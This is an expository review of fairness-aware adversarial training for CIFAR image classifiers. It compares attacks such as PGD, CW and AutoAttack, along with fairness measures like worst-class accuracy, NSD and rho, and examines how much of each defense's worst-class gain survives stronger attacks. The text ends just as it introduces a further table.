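# Do fairness-aware adversarial defenses keep their worst-class gains under strong attacks?

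## What the defenses claim and what makes an attack strong

Adversarial examples are inputs, usually images, deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies them. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training, the main defense, trains an image classifier on such images so that it learns to resist them. The protection is partial and varies by class, so a network that withstands attacks on most pictures of cars may fail on most pictures of cats. Since 2021, researchers have proposed fairness-aware defenses, which modify adversarial training to make the weakest classes more robust. "Fairness" here concerns categories of image, not groups of people. Papers on these defenses report gains for the weakest class, but the size of a gain depends on the attack used to measure it, and attacks vary greatly in strength.

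Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 test images per class. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the most an attacker may change any pixel value, usually 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255 brightness scale. Robust accuracy is the share of test images the model still classifies correctly after an attack within that budget. Worst-class robust accuracy is the lowest robust accuracy of any class.

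### Adversarial training and the gap between classes

Adversarial training took its standard form when Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its true label, θ the network's weights, δ the change to the image and S the set of changes the budget allows. L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images.

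The baseline in most of the fairness studies is a variant called TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split a model's robust error into natural error, meaning mistakes on untouched images, and boundary error, meaning images that the model gets right but that lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted change tips them over. TRADES gives each kind of error its own term. For several classes, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, write it, the objective is:

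$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big( \mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \beta \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i), f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big) \Big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction on the changed image has moved from the prediction on the clean one, and β sets how heavily the loss penalises that movement. The true label appears only in the CE term, so the KL term penalises any shift in the prediction, whether or not the clean prediction was right.

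Zhang and colleagues illustrate the tension between the two kinds of error with points on a line whose label flips at every interval of length ε. A classifier that labels every point correctly has no natural error, but an attacker can change all of its answers, so its robust accuracy is 0%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the points, but no attack can change its answers, so its robust accuracy is 50%. That average does not show that it scores 100% on the positive class and 0% on the negative class.

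Real networks show a milder version of this. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that "cat" was much more vulnerable than the other CIFAR-10 classes, although the training set had the same number of images of each. Normally trained networks already had a gap between classes, and adversarial training tended to widen it. Benz and colleagues warned that an average could give a false sense of security, since an attacker can concentrate on the weak class, which for a self-driving car might be "human".

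*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports large gaps between average and worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, averaged 94.57% on clean images and scored 86.30% on its worst class. After standard adversarial training, those figures were 84.03% and 63.90%. Under attack by PGD, a gradient method described below, the adversarially trained network averaged 49.34% and scored 21.00% on its worst class. The pattern holds across many models. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) examined 17 robust CIFAR-10 models with a measure that requires no attack and found that "cat" was the weakest class in 76% of them.

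A class can have low robust accuracy partly because the dataset contains other classes similar to it. Lee and colleagues trained one robust classifier on cats and four other kinds of animal, and another on the same cats and four classes that are not animals. Cats had the lowest accuracy of the five classes in the first classifier and the highest in the second. When an attack makes the network misclassify a cat, the network usually labels it a dog or some other similar class, seldom a truck.

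### How fairness-aware defenses act

Most of these defenses adjust training separately for each class. Reweighting multiplies the training loss of a weak class by a larger number, so a mistake on a cat adds more to the loss than the same mistake on a car. Remargining gives the weak class a different perturbation budget in training, normally a larger one, which pushes the decision boundary further from its images. In one configuration that Zhao and colleagues tried, class weights could rise to 2.5 and a class's training budget could double to 16/255, while the test budget stayed at 8/255. They classify FRL (Fair Robust Learning), CFA and DAFA as combining reweighting with remargining, and BAT (Balance Adversarial Training), WAT and Fair-ARD as only reweighting. Lee and colleagues based DAFA on their experiment with the animals. It restrains the classes that resemble the weak one more than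 it restrains distant ones.

Zhao and colleagues changed the training labels. A soft label spreads some probability over the wrong classes, and sharper labels, which spread less, influence training more. The researchers gave the hard classes sharp labels, with 5% of the probability on wrong answers, and the easy classes smooth ones, with 35%. Compared with using 20% for every class, this raised the two hardest classes on ResNet-18 from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average barely changed, from 52.12% to 52.36%. Their full method automates this by taking labels from a larger "teacher" network and sharpening or smoothing them for each class during training.

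Papers in this field typically claim similar gains of several points for the weakest class, with little or no loss on average. Zhao and colleagues measured the gains above with PGD.

### How the attacks work

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, solves the inner maximum of adversarial training approximately, one small step at a time. It starts from the original image plus random noise that stays within the budget. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, which tells the attacker whether making that pixel brighter or darker would hurt the prediction. Each pixel moves by a fixed step α in the harmful direction. Any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value goes back to the edge of the permitted range, and the procedure repeats:

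$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Π stands for the projection back into the budget. With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel with brightness 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108, and four steps in the same direction bring it from the centre to the edge of that range. The number after the name is the number of steps, so PGD-20 has twenty. An evaluator may also run the attack from several random starting points and keep any successful result.

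Mądry and colleagues had grounds for trusting PGD. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of ten test images, five from CIFAR-10 and five from the handwritten-digit set MNIST, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

Later defenses exposed PGD's weaknesses. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. The result depends heavily on the step size, and the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, so a high step count is little evidence that an attack is strong. Cross-entropy can fail numerically when the network puts almost all its probability on the right class,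 because every term of the gradient then shrinks towards zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so small values do no harm, but a value that the computer rounds to exactly zero has no sign, and PGD leaves that pixel unchanged.

In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 model classified 79.67% of images correctly under an improved PGD with cross-entropy, but 40.22% under their full set of attacks. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant made PGD much more effective against it, although this changes none of the model's decisions. This is a case of gradient masking, where a defense makes gradients useless to an attacker without making the model robust.

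The CW attack replaces the loss. It comes from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which compared seven candidate objectives for an attacker. The one that caught on works on the logits, the raw class scores z that the network produces before it turns them into probabilities:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y) = -z_y + \max_{i \ne y} z_i$$

The CW loss is the score of the strongest wrong class minus the score of the right one. The model makes a mistake when this difference is above zero, so increasing it pushes the model directly toward an error. The original CW attack searched for the smallest change that would fool the model. Robustness tests commonly fix the perturbation budget instead and run PGD with the CW loss in place of cross-entropy.

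AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled from four attacks, needs no tuning for each new defense. Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. It begins with a large step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent updates raised the loss, or if the best result has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best image found so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses the DLR loss, which divides the CW margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so that rescaling the logits does not change the loss. This version targets nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that carries an image across a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those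 that help, for up to 5,000 queries to the model.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein applied it to 49 published deterministic models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, by more than ten points in 13 cases. The published TRADES model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 56.43% to 53.08%. The targeted DLR attack alone brought it to 53.10%, while the weakest of the four attacks left it at 59.43%. On a different model, the strongest single attack left 20.44% and the four together left 18.50%, because they succeeded on different images.

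Some fairness studies, including DAFA's, use adaptive auto attack (A3) instead. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) designed it to reach AutoAttack's scores with far less computing, as described in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*. They noticed that the starting directions that lead to successful attacks on a given model are not random, so A3 tries random directions in its first round, records which ones worked, and biases later rounds towards them. At each new round it also ranks the images by loss and drops a growing share of those with the lowest loss, up to 97% in the end, because an attack on them seems unlikely to succeed.

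On all 47 models, A3 gave a lower score than AutoAttack, by 0.1 points on average, with roughly a tenth of the forward passes through the network. On average, scores under the two attacks are therefore close to interchangeable. But Liu and colleagues did not break their results down by class, and on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a difference of 0.1 points in the average would be a full point if it all fell on one class.

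### Why a score under attack is only an upper bound

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no permitted change causes a mistake. An attack tries only a tiny fraction of the permitted changes. If one of them fools the model, the image is not robust, and anyone can confirm this by running the altered image through the network. If none does, the image may be robust, or the attack may have missed a change that works. Measured robust accuracy is therefore always equal to or higher than true robust accuracy.

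A better attack can therefore lower a score but can never prove that the score is right. Mądry and colleagues had already noted that nobody can be certain an attack has found the worst example. Setting a lower bound requires a mathematical proof that certain images are safe. One MNIST model in Croce and Hein's tests came with such a proof. The original paper had reported 96.38%, AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%, and the verified lower bound was 93.32%, so the true value lies within the 0.64 points between the last two. Bounds that tight normally can't be obtained for the larger CIFAR-10 networks in the fairness studies.

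The argument holds for each class separately, including the weakest. It also means that the lowest accuracy any attack has produced is the best estimate, whatever the attack's reputation. In Zhao and colleagues' results for ResNet-18, BAT scores 47.49% under CW and 48.18% under AutoAttack. If both figures come from the same weights and the same images, the true value is at most 47.49%, and CW succeeded on some images where AutoAttack failed.

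### How much of a gain a stronger attack leaves

A defense's worst-class gain under an attack is the defended model's worst-class robust accuracy minus the baseline's, both measured under that attack. The worst class can differ between the two models, as when the baseline is weakest on cats and the defended model on deer. The share of the gain that a defense keeps is its gain under a strong attack divided by its gain under a weak one.

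Each measured score is an upper bound because it equals the true score plus whatever the attack missed. The measured gain is the difference between two such scores, so it equals the true gain, plus what the attack missed in the defended model, minus what it missed in the baseline. That difference is not a bound on the true gain, because a weak attack inflates the gain when it fails more often on the defended model's weakest class than on the baseline's, and understates it when it fails less often. A stronger attack can therefore raise or lower the gain, even though it can only lower each score.

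Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline's weakest class scores 30% under a weak attack and 26% under a strong one. The defended model's weakest class scores 36% under the weak attack, a gain of six points. What happens to the claim depends on how far the defended model falls:

| Outcome | Defended model, weak attack | Defended model, strong attack | Gain, weak attack | Gain, strong attack | Share of the gain kept |
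|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gain stays | 36% | 32% | 6 points | 6 points | 100% |
| The gain shrinks | 36% | 28% | 6 points | 2 points | 33% |
| The gain vanishes | 36% | 26% | 6 points | 0 points | 0% |
| The gain reverses | 36% | 24% | 6 points | −2 points | −33% |

The share can also exceed 100%, if the baseline loses more accuracy than the defended model. When a gain shrinks, some of the images that seemed to have become robust were only harder for the weak attack to break. When a gain reverses, someone who chose the defense to help the weakest class has left that class worse off than the baseline would have. A gain that holds under the attacks tried so far could still shrink under a better one. The share is also unreliable when the initial gain is small. If the weak attack shows a gain of half a point, which is five images in a class of 1,000, a handful of images can swing the share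 from zero to well over 100%.

Tests of average robustness do not show whether a defense keeps its worst-class gain under a strong attack. Each class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so a four-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.4 points, and a small rise elsewhere can hide it. In the "shrinks" row, both models could average 50% under the weak attack and 47% under the strong one, even though the defended model loses two thirds of its worst-class gain over the baseline.

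Models with nearly equal average accuracy under attack can differ by several points on their weakest class. Under AutoAttack, Zhao and colleagues measured an average of 48.18% for BAT, the fairness-aware defense, and 48.17% for TRADES. On the weakest class, BAT scored 20.7% and TRADES 25.9%. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust models, ranks entries by average accuracy under AutoAttack, so the two would be practically tied there.

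## What each fairness measure rewards

A robustness test on CIFAR-10 gives ten accuracies for each model, one per class, and a fairness measure reduces them to a single number. Two reasonable measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. Let $a_k$ be the robust accuracy of class k under a given attack, C the number of classes and $\bar{a}$ the average of $a_k$ over all classes.

In *WAT*, Li and Liu (2023) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five methods and reported several measures for each model under the CW attack. The baseline was TRADES, and two models used FRL, one with reweighting only and one with reweighting and remargining. Another used cost-sensitive learning, a form of reweighting that Benz and colleagues borrowed from work on datasets with unequal class sizes. The last used Li and Liu's own method, WAT (worst-class adversarial training), which tests the network on held-out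 images in every epoch and gives each class a weight that grows exponentially with its accumulated loss. The same rule sets a weight for the average loss over all classes.

### The weakest class and the weakest tenth

Worst-class accuracy is the simplest measure:

$$\min_k a_k$$

Worst-class robust accuracy suits a setting in which the attacker chooses the target. A model that is equally poor on every class scores poorly on it, but not on most of the other measures.

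The weakness of worst-class accuracy is that it measures only one class. Under AutoAttack, cost-sensitive learning scored 29.2% on its worst class and WAT scored 30.1%, a difference of nine images. Their average accuracies were 40.32% and 46.04%, so WAT classified 572 more of the 10,000 test images correctly.

Worst-class accuracy is also coarse when each class has few test images. CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, has 100 test images per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by one percentage point. Under AutoAttack, TRADES and FRL with reweighting both had a worst-class accuracy of 1% on this dataset.

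Averaging over the weakest 10% of classes softens this problem. With the classes sorted from weakest to strongest and m equal to a tenth of C, the measure is:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} a_{(k)}$$

Zhao and colleagues report accuracy on the weakest tenth of classes for CIFAR-100. This covers ten classes and 1,000 images, so one image changes the result by 0.1 percentage points. Under AutoAttack, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES scored 3.2%, and one trained with ABSLD, their own soft-label method, scored 5.6%. On CIFAR-10, the weakest tenth is a single class, so this measure is the same as worst-class accuracy.

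An average over ten classes can hide a class with no robustness. A score of 5% could mean that all ten classes are at 5%, or that five are at 10% and five at zero. The average is also easy to confuse with worst-class accuracy. Lee and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both have a table column headed "Worst", but the 1.33% that Lee and colleagues report there for TRADES on CIFAR-100 is for the single weakest class.

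### Variance, standard deviation and NSD

Class-wise variance takes all classes into account:

$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}(a_k-\bar{a})^2$$

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as accuracy. Both are zero when all classes are equally robust, even if the model scores 0% on every class. A class ten points above the average adds as much to the variance as one ten points below, so a defense can lower the variance by making its strong classes weaker.

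Cost-sensitive learning shows a milder version of this. Under CW it had by far the lowest variance of Li and Liu's five models, 0.0027 against 0.0269 for TRADES (standard deviations of 5.2 and 16.4 points, calculated from those figures). It also had the lowest average accuracy, 41.60% against 50.38% for TRADES. WAT was six points more accurate on average and two points more accurate on the worst class, but its variance was more than five times as large. Choosing between the two by variance would therefore favor the model that is worse on both accuracies. Li and Liu conclude that variance is a poor measure because it ignores the trade-off between average and worst-class accuracy.

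NSD, the normalized standard deviation, is meant to account for the average as well:

$$\mathrm{NSD} = \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{CV}}}{\bar{a}}$$

NSD is the standard deviation of the class accuracies divided by their average, and lower is better. Zhao and colleagues, who use it as their main combined measure, correctly reason that a smaller spread and a higher average both reduce it. But NSD penalizes a low average only weakly. Calculated from Li and Liu's table, it is 0.125 for cost-sensitive learning and 0.255 for WAT. Cost-sensitive learning still looks much fairer, even though its average is 13% lower than WAT's, because its standard deviation is 57% lower. Halving the accuracy of every class would leave NSD unchanged.

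The same thing happens on a smaller scale in Zhao and colleagues' own results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. NSD favours FRL, at 0.280 against 0.297 for DAFA, but DAFA has higher accuracy both on average (48.05% against 46.54%) and on the worst class (29.0% against 28.1%).

NSD values from different datasets are not comparable either. For TRADES under AutoAttack, NSD is 0.350 on CIFAR-10 and 0.756 on CIFAR-100. Multiplying NSD by the average accuracy gives similar standard deviations of 16.9 and 17.8 points. NSD more than doubles mainly because the average accuracy is about half as high on CIFAR-100.

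### The best class against the worst

The gap between the best and worst class and the ratio between them are

$$\max_k a_k-\min_k a_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\max_k a_k}{\min_k a_k}$$

The gap and the ratio between best-class and worst-class accuracy are easy to explain to someone who doesn't know what variance is, but they ignore the classes in between, and both improve when the best class gets worse. The ratio is also unstable when worst-class accuracy is near zero. If the worst class of CIFAR-100 rises from one correct image to two, the ratio halves, and if no image is correct, the ratio is undefined.

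In GF-Score, Shah and colleagues call the gap the Robustness Disparity Index (RDI). They measure it on $\Omega_k$, a score for each class that they calculate from the model's confidence without running an attack. The score is an average lower bound on how far an attacker must move an image to change the prediction, so higher values mean more robustness.

$$\mathrm{RDI}=\max_k\Omega_k-\min_k\Omega_k$$

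Among the 17 CIFAR-10 models, Wu2020 has the lowest RDI, at 0.111. Its strongest classes score 0.158 and its weakest 0.047. Its overall score is the second lowest of the 17, so its classes are close together largely because none of them is very robust. Augustin_WRN_ext has an RDI of 0.319, nearly three times as large, but its weakest class scores 0.335, more than double the strongest class of Wu2020. Augustin_WRN_ext is also the more even of the two when measured by the ratio of best to worst class instead of the gap. Calculated from the per-class scores, the ratio is about 2.0 for Augustin_WRN_ext and 3.4 for Wu2020.

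A second index adapts the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. The Normalized Robustness Gini Coefficient (NRGC) compares every pair of classes and divides by the mean score $\bar{\Omega}$:

$$\mathrm{NRGC}=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|\Omega_i-\Omega_j|}{2C^2\,\bar{\Omega}}$$

This measure is zero when all classes are equally robust and approaches one when a single class holds all the robustness. Unlike RDI, it reflects the classes between the best and worst and measures inequality relative to the average. Like NSD, it does not change if every class score falls by the same proportion.

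Choosing between RDI and NRGC changes one of Shah and colleagues' main findings. They report that models with higher overall scores tend to have a higher RDI, and read this as evidence of a tension between robustness and fairness. The index itself produces part of that relationship, since a model whose scores are all near zero cannot have a large gap between them. By NRGC, the five CIFAR-10 models with the highest overall scores are also the five most equal. For the five models tested on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, the order by RDI is the exact reverse of the order by NRGC. Whether robust models are less fair therefore depends on whether fairness means a small absolute gap or a small relative one.

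Their other two indices bring the level of robustness back in. Worst-Case Class Robustness (WCR) is the lowest class score, $\min_k\Omega_k$. It has the same strengths as worst-class accuracy, and the same trouble at the bottom of the scale: two of the ImageNet models score 0.000 and tie. The Fairness-Penalized GREAT Score (FP-GREAT) subtracts a penalty from the mean:

$$\text{FP-GREAT}=\bar{\Omega}-\lambda\cdot\mathrm{RDI}$$

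GREAT is the overall score the method builds on, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Shah and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which raises Wu2020 only from 16th place to 14th, a more sensible result than its first place by RDI. But the penalty still rewards levelling down. With ten classes, lowering the strongest class's score by 0.10 reduces the mean by 0.01 and the penalty by 0.05, so the model's score rises by 0.04, as long as that class remains the strongest.

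### How rho trades the worst class against the average

Li and Liu proposed rho to show in one number how much worst-class accuracy a defense gains and how much average accuracy it loses. They did so after an experiment in which they changed the weight of the weakest class in TRADES training. Raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.15 increased worst-class accuracy by 23.1% and reduced average accuracy by only 0.09%. Raising it further, to 0.25, lowered both.

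Let W and A be the baseline's worst-class and average accuracy, and W′ and A′ those of the defended model. Then:

$$\rho=\frac{W'-W}{W}-\frac{A-A'}{A}$$

The first term is the relative gain of the worst class and the second is the relative loss of the average. The baseline itself scores zero, and higher is better. Under AutoAttack, TRADES scored 21.7% on its worst class and 48.64% on average, and WAT scored 30.1% and 46.04%:

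$$\rho=\frac{30.1-21.7}{21.7}-\frac{48.64-46.04}{48.64}=0.387-0.053=0.33$$

Because rho's two terms have different denominators, a one-point gain on the worst class here offsets a loss of 48.64/21.7, or about 2.2 points, of average accuracy. Li and Liu tested WAT's main setting, which controls how strongly the class weights react to losses. A more aggressive setting raised worst-class accuracy from 30.1% to 31.1% and cut the average from 46.04% to 43.98%. That is ten more correct images in the weakest class and 206 fewer across the whole test set. Rho barely moved, from 0.334 to 0.337, so by this measure the trade is roughly even, though some users would accept it and others would not.

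Rho becomes misleading when the baseline's worst-class accuracy is close to zero. On CIFAR-100 under CW, TRADES scored 1% on its worst class and FRL with reweighting scored 2%, a difference of one image out of 100 that chance could easily produce. Average accuracy fell from 24.87% to 22.39%. Rho is therefore (2 − 1)/1 minus (24.87 − 22.39)/24.87, or 0.90, far above WAT's 0.33 on CIFAR-10, where WAT classified 84 more images correctly in its worst class. With one fewer correct image in FRL's worst class, rho would have been −0.10. Under AutoAttack, the same FRL model's worst-class accuracy stayed at 1%, and rho was −0.105.

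When the baseline's worst-class accuracy is 1%, a one-point gain there counts as much in rho as almost 25 points of average accuracy. A model that scored 2% on all 100 classes would have a rho of 0.08 and would count as an improvement on TRADES. If the baseline's worst-class accuracy were zero, rho would be undefined.

Lee and colleagues' results have the same distortion, but it is less extreme. On CIFAR-10, DAFA raised worst-class accuracy from 21.31% to 30.53%, for a rho of 0.42. On CIFAR-100, it raised worst-class accuracy by only one point, from 1.33% to 2.33%, but rho is much higher, at 0.73.

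Rho also depends heavily on which baseline a study uses. Lee and colleagues compared CFA with two versions of TRADES on STL-10, another ten-class image dataset. They trained the first version with their own settings and the second with CFA's. CFA scores 31.88% on average and 7.69% on the worst class in both comparisons, but its rho is 0.01 against the first baseline and 0.52 against the second, because the second baseline was weaker. For FRL on the same dataset, rho rises from −0.05 to 0.09 with the same change of baseline.

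Li and Liu's paper is the source to use for the formula, because Lee and colleagues' appendix misprints it. The appendix writes the average term as A′ − A but still subtracts it, so a loss of average accuracy would raise the score. Their tables follow the original definition. For DAFA on CIFAR-10, the worst-class term is 0.433 and the loss of average accuracy is 0.015. The difference rounds to 0.42, the score in the table, while the misprinted formula would give 0.45. The error would matter more for other methods. CFA scores 0.32 and FRL 0.11 in the table, but the misprinted formula would put FRL ahead, with 0.32 to CFA's 0.28.

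### Five models in different orders

Ranking Li and Liu's five models by each measure under CW shows where the rankings differ. The NSD values are calculated from the published variances and averages.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-class accuracy | Variance | NSD | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 50.38% (1st) | 24.1% (5th) | 0.0269 (5th) | 0.326 (5th) | 0 (5th) |
| FRL, reweighting | 47.80% (2nd) | 27.8% (4th) | 0.0215 (4th) | 0.307 (4th) | 0.102 (4th) |
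| FRL, reweighting and remargining | 47.45% (4th) | 28.1% (3rd) | 0.0172 (3rd) | 0.276 (3rd) | 0.108 (3rd) |
| Cost-sensitive learning | 41.60% (5th) | 31.3% (2nd) | 0.0027 (1st) | 0.125 (1st) | 0.124 (2nd) |
| WAT | 47.57% (3rd) | 33.3% (1st) | 0.0147 (2nd) | 0.255 (2nd) | 0.326 (1st) |

TRADES ranks first by average accuracy and last by every other measure. The fairness measures all give the same order for the bottom three places, but WAT ranks first by worst-class accuracy and rho, while cost-sensitive learning ranks first by variance and NSD. Standard deviation always gives the same order as variance. The methods can't be ranked by gap or ratio because the table has no best-class accuracies.

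Rho and worst-class accuracy can also rank defenses differently. Under PGD-100, cost-sensitive learning had higher worst-class accuracy than FRL with both techniques (33.8% versus 32.0%) but a lower rho (0.179 versus 0.221), because it lost much more average accuracy. Even under CW, where cost-sensitive learning ranks second on rho, it correctly classified 72 more images than TRADES in the worst class but 878 fewer across the whole test set.

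### The smallest useful set of numbers

To support a claim about the weakest class, a study needs to report at least the average and worst-class robust accuracy of both the baseline and the defended model, all under the strongest attack available. Readers can calculate rho from these accuracies, but they can't recover the accuracies from rho alone. Having the raw accuracies also helps readers catch errors. In Li and Liu's results for a larger network, WAT's rho on clean images is listed as 0.062, the same value as for ResNet-18, but the accuracies beside it give 0.134.

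When each class has only 100 test images, a comparison should report the mean accuracy of the weakest 10% of classes as well as the worst-class accuracy for both models, which brings the total to six numbers. Variance and NSD add information about the middle classes, but a list of all the class accuracies does that better. On CIFAR-10 the list has ten numbers per model, and a reader can calculate every accuracy-based measure from it.

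## The same models under weak and strong attacks

Two papers that train the same model on the same dataset can report different accuracies for its weakest class. Under AutoAttack, the weakest CIFAR-10 class of a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES scored 21.7% in Li and Liu's tests and 25.9% in those of Zhao and colleagues. That 4.2-point difference is as large as many of the gains reported for fairness-aware defenses, so a gain under PGD in one paper can't be compared with a gain under AutoAttack in another. To measure how a stronger attack changes a gain, researchers have to run different attacks on the same trained models. Li and Liu did this in 2023 for WAT and four other methods, and several later papers have done the same. The gains and shares below are calculated from the published accuracies.

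### How WAT trains a network

Li and Liu designed WAT to minimize the loss of the weakest class directly. Let $R_k$ be the average loss on attacked images of class k, and $R_0$ the average loss over all C classes. WAT looks for the network f that solves:

$$\min_f \; \max_{0 \le k \le C} R_k(f)$$

Including $R_0$ does not change the maximum, since an average cannot exceed its largest member. It does affect training, because it gives the overall loss its own weight, so part of each update still treats all classes equally.

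Li and Liu treat the problem as a repeated game. In each round the learner spreads its effort over C + 1 options (one for each class and one for the average), and then finds out how large the loss was on each. They set aside 300 of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images in each class to measure these losses. All the weights start equal, and in epoch t they are:

$$w_k^t=\frac{\exp\big(\eta\sum_{i<t}L_k(f^i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{C}\exp\big(\eta\sum_{i<t}L_j(f^i)\big)}$$

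$L_k(f^i)$ is the loss of class k on the held-out images in epoch i, and η controls how strongly the weights depend on these losses. The main CIFAR-10 results use η = 0.1. At that value, a class whose loss stays 0.5 above another's has 2.7 times the other's weight after 20 epochs and about 148 times after 100. Because the losses add up over training, a class that has lagged for a long time keeps a high weight for a while after it catches up.

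The paper includes a guarantee for this procedure, for losses between 0 and 1 and under some further assumptions:

$$\max_k \min_t L_k(f^t) \le \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=0}^{C} w_k^t L_k(f^t) + \frac{\log(C+1)}{T\eta}$$

T is the number of epochs. With 100 epochs, ten classes and η at 0.1, the last term is 0.24, which makes the bound loose for a loss that cannot exceed 1. The left side also uses each class's loss from its own best epoch. Cats may have had their lowest loss in epoch 60 and deer in epoch 90, but a user has to pick one network, and its worst-class loss can be higher than the bound. The theorem covers the TRADES loss that WAT uses in training, not AutoAttack, so only experiments can show whether the gain survives a strong attack.

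### WAT's gains under three attacks

Li and Liu trained all five models with the same perturbation budget of 8/255 and tested them with PGD-100, the CW attack and the standard version of AutoAttack. PGD-100 and CW used the same budget and small step size, so they differ mainly in the loss that the attacker tries to increase.

The table gives the worst-class accuracy of each ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the gain over TRADES in brackets. The last column is the gain under AutoAttack divided by the gain under PGD-100.

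| Method (ResNet-18) | PGD-100 | CW | AutoAttack | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 25.2% | 24.1% | 21.7% | – |
| FRL, reweighting | 30.8% (+5.6) | 27.8% (+3.7) | 25.4% (+3.7) | 66% |
| FRL, reweighting and remargining | 32.0% (+6.8) | 28.1% (+4.0) | 26.1% (+4.4) | 65% |
| Cost-sensitive learning | 33.8% (+8.6) | 31.3% (+7.2) | 29.2% (+7.5) | 87% |
| WAT | 36.6% (+11.4) | 33.3% (+9.2) | 30.1% (+8.4) | 74% |

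Every worst-class gain is smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD-100, but none disappears. WAT's gain falls from 11.4 points to 8.4, a loss of about a quarter, and both versions of FRL lose about a third of theirs. Cost-sensitive learning keeps the largest share of its gain, but its average accuracy is by far the lowest of the five.

Most of the shrinkage in worst-class gains happens between PGD-100 and CW. FRL with reweighting loses 1.9 points of its gain at that step and none between CW and AutoAttack. For two of the methods, the gain is slightly larger under AutoAttack than under CW. Only WAT's gain shrinks further under AutoAttack, by 0.8 points. On this network, then, replacing cross-entropy with a margin loss causes nearly all of the shrinkage, and AutoAttack's more elaborate procedure adds little.

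The choice of attack also affects how the defenses compare. WAT leads cost-sensitive learning by 28 images in the worst class under PGD-100 and by nine under AutoAttack. FRL with both techniques ranks above cost-sensitive learning by rho under PGD-100 but below it under AutoAttack (0.147 against 0.175).

Li and Liu repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, a much larger network. More of each gain survives there:

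| Method (WideResNet-34-10) | PGD-100 | CW | AutoAttack | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 23.3% | 22.8% | 20.9% | – |
| FRL, reweighting | 30.0% (+6.7) | 29.1% (+6.3) | 27.1% (+6.2) | 93% |
| FRL, reweighting and remargining | 32.9% (+9.6) | 32.2% (+9.4) | 28.6% (+7.7) | 80% |
| Cost-sensitive learning | 32.2% (+8.9) | 30.8% (+8.0) | 29.4% (+8.5) | 96% |
| WAT | 34.9% (+11.6) | 33.4% (+10.6) | 30.7% (+9.8) | 84% |

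WAT's gain under PGD-100 is nearly the same on the two networks, 11.4 and 11.6 points, but under AutoAttack it is 8.4 on the small network and 9.8 on the large one. The order of the defenses changes here too. FRL with both techniques beats cost-sensitive learning by 0.7 points under PGD-100 but trails it by 0.8 under AutoAttack.

On the larger network, however, the gains shrink at a different step. FRL with both techniques keeps 9.4 of its 9.6 points of gain under CW, then loses 1.7 points between CW and AutoAttack. Using CW as a substitute for AutoAttack would therefore overstate FRL's gain on this network by more than a fifth, although the ResNet-18 results alone might have suggested that CW was good enough.

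On CIFAR-100 the same comparison shows very little, because WAT's gain over TRADES is only two images. The weakest class scored 3% for TRADES and 5% for WAT under PGD-100, and 1% for TRADES and 3% for WAT under both CW and AutoAttack, so WAT keeps its whole gain.

### Average and worst-class drops

A defense's worst-class gain shrinks when the defended model loses more worst-class accuracy than the baseline does. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the attack changed from PGD-100 to AutoAttack, on average and in its worst class.

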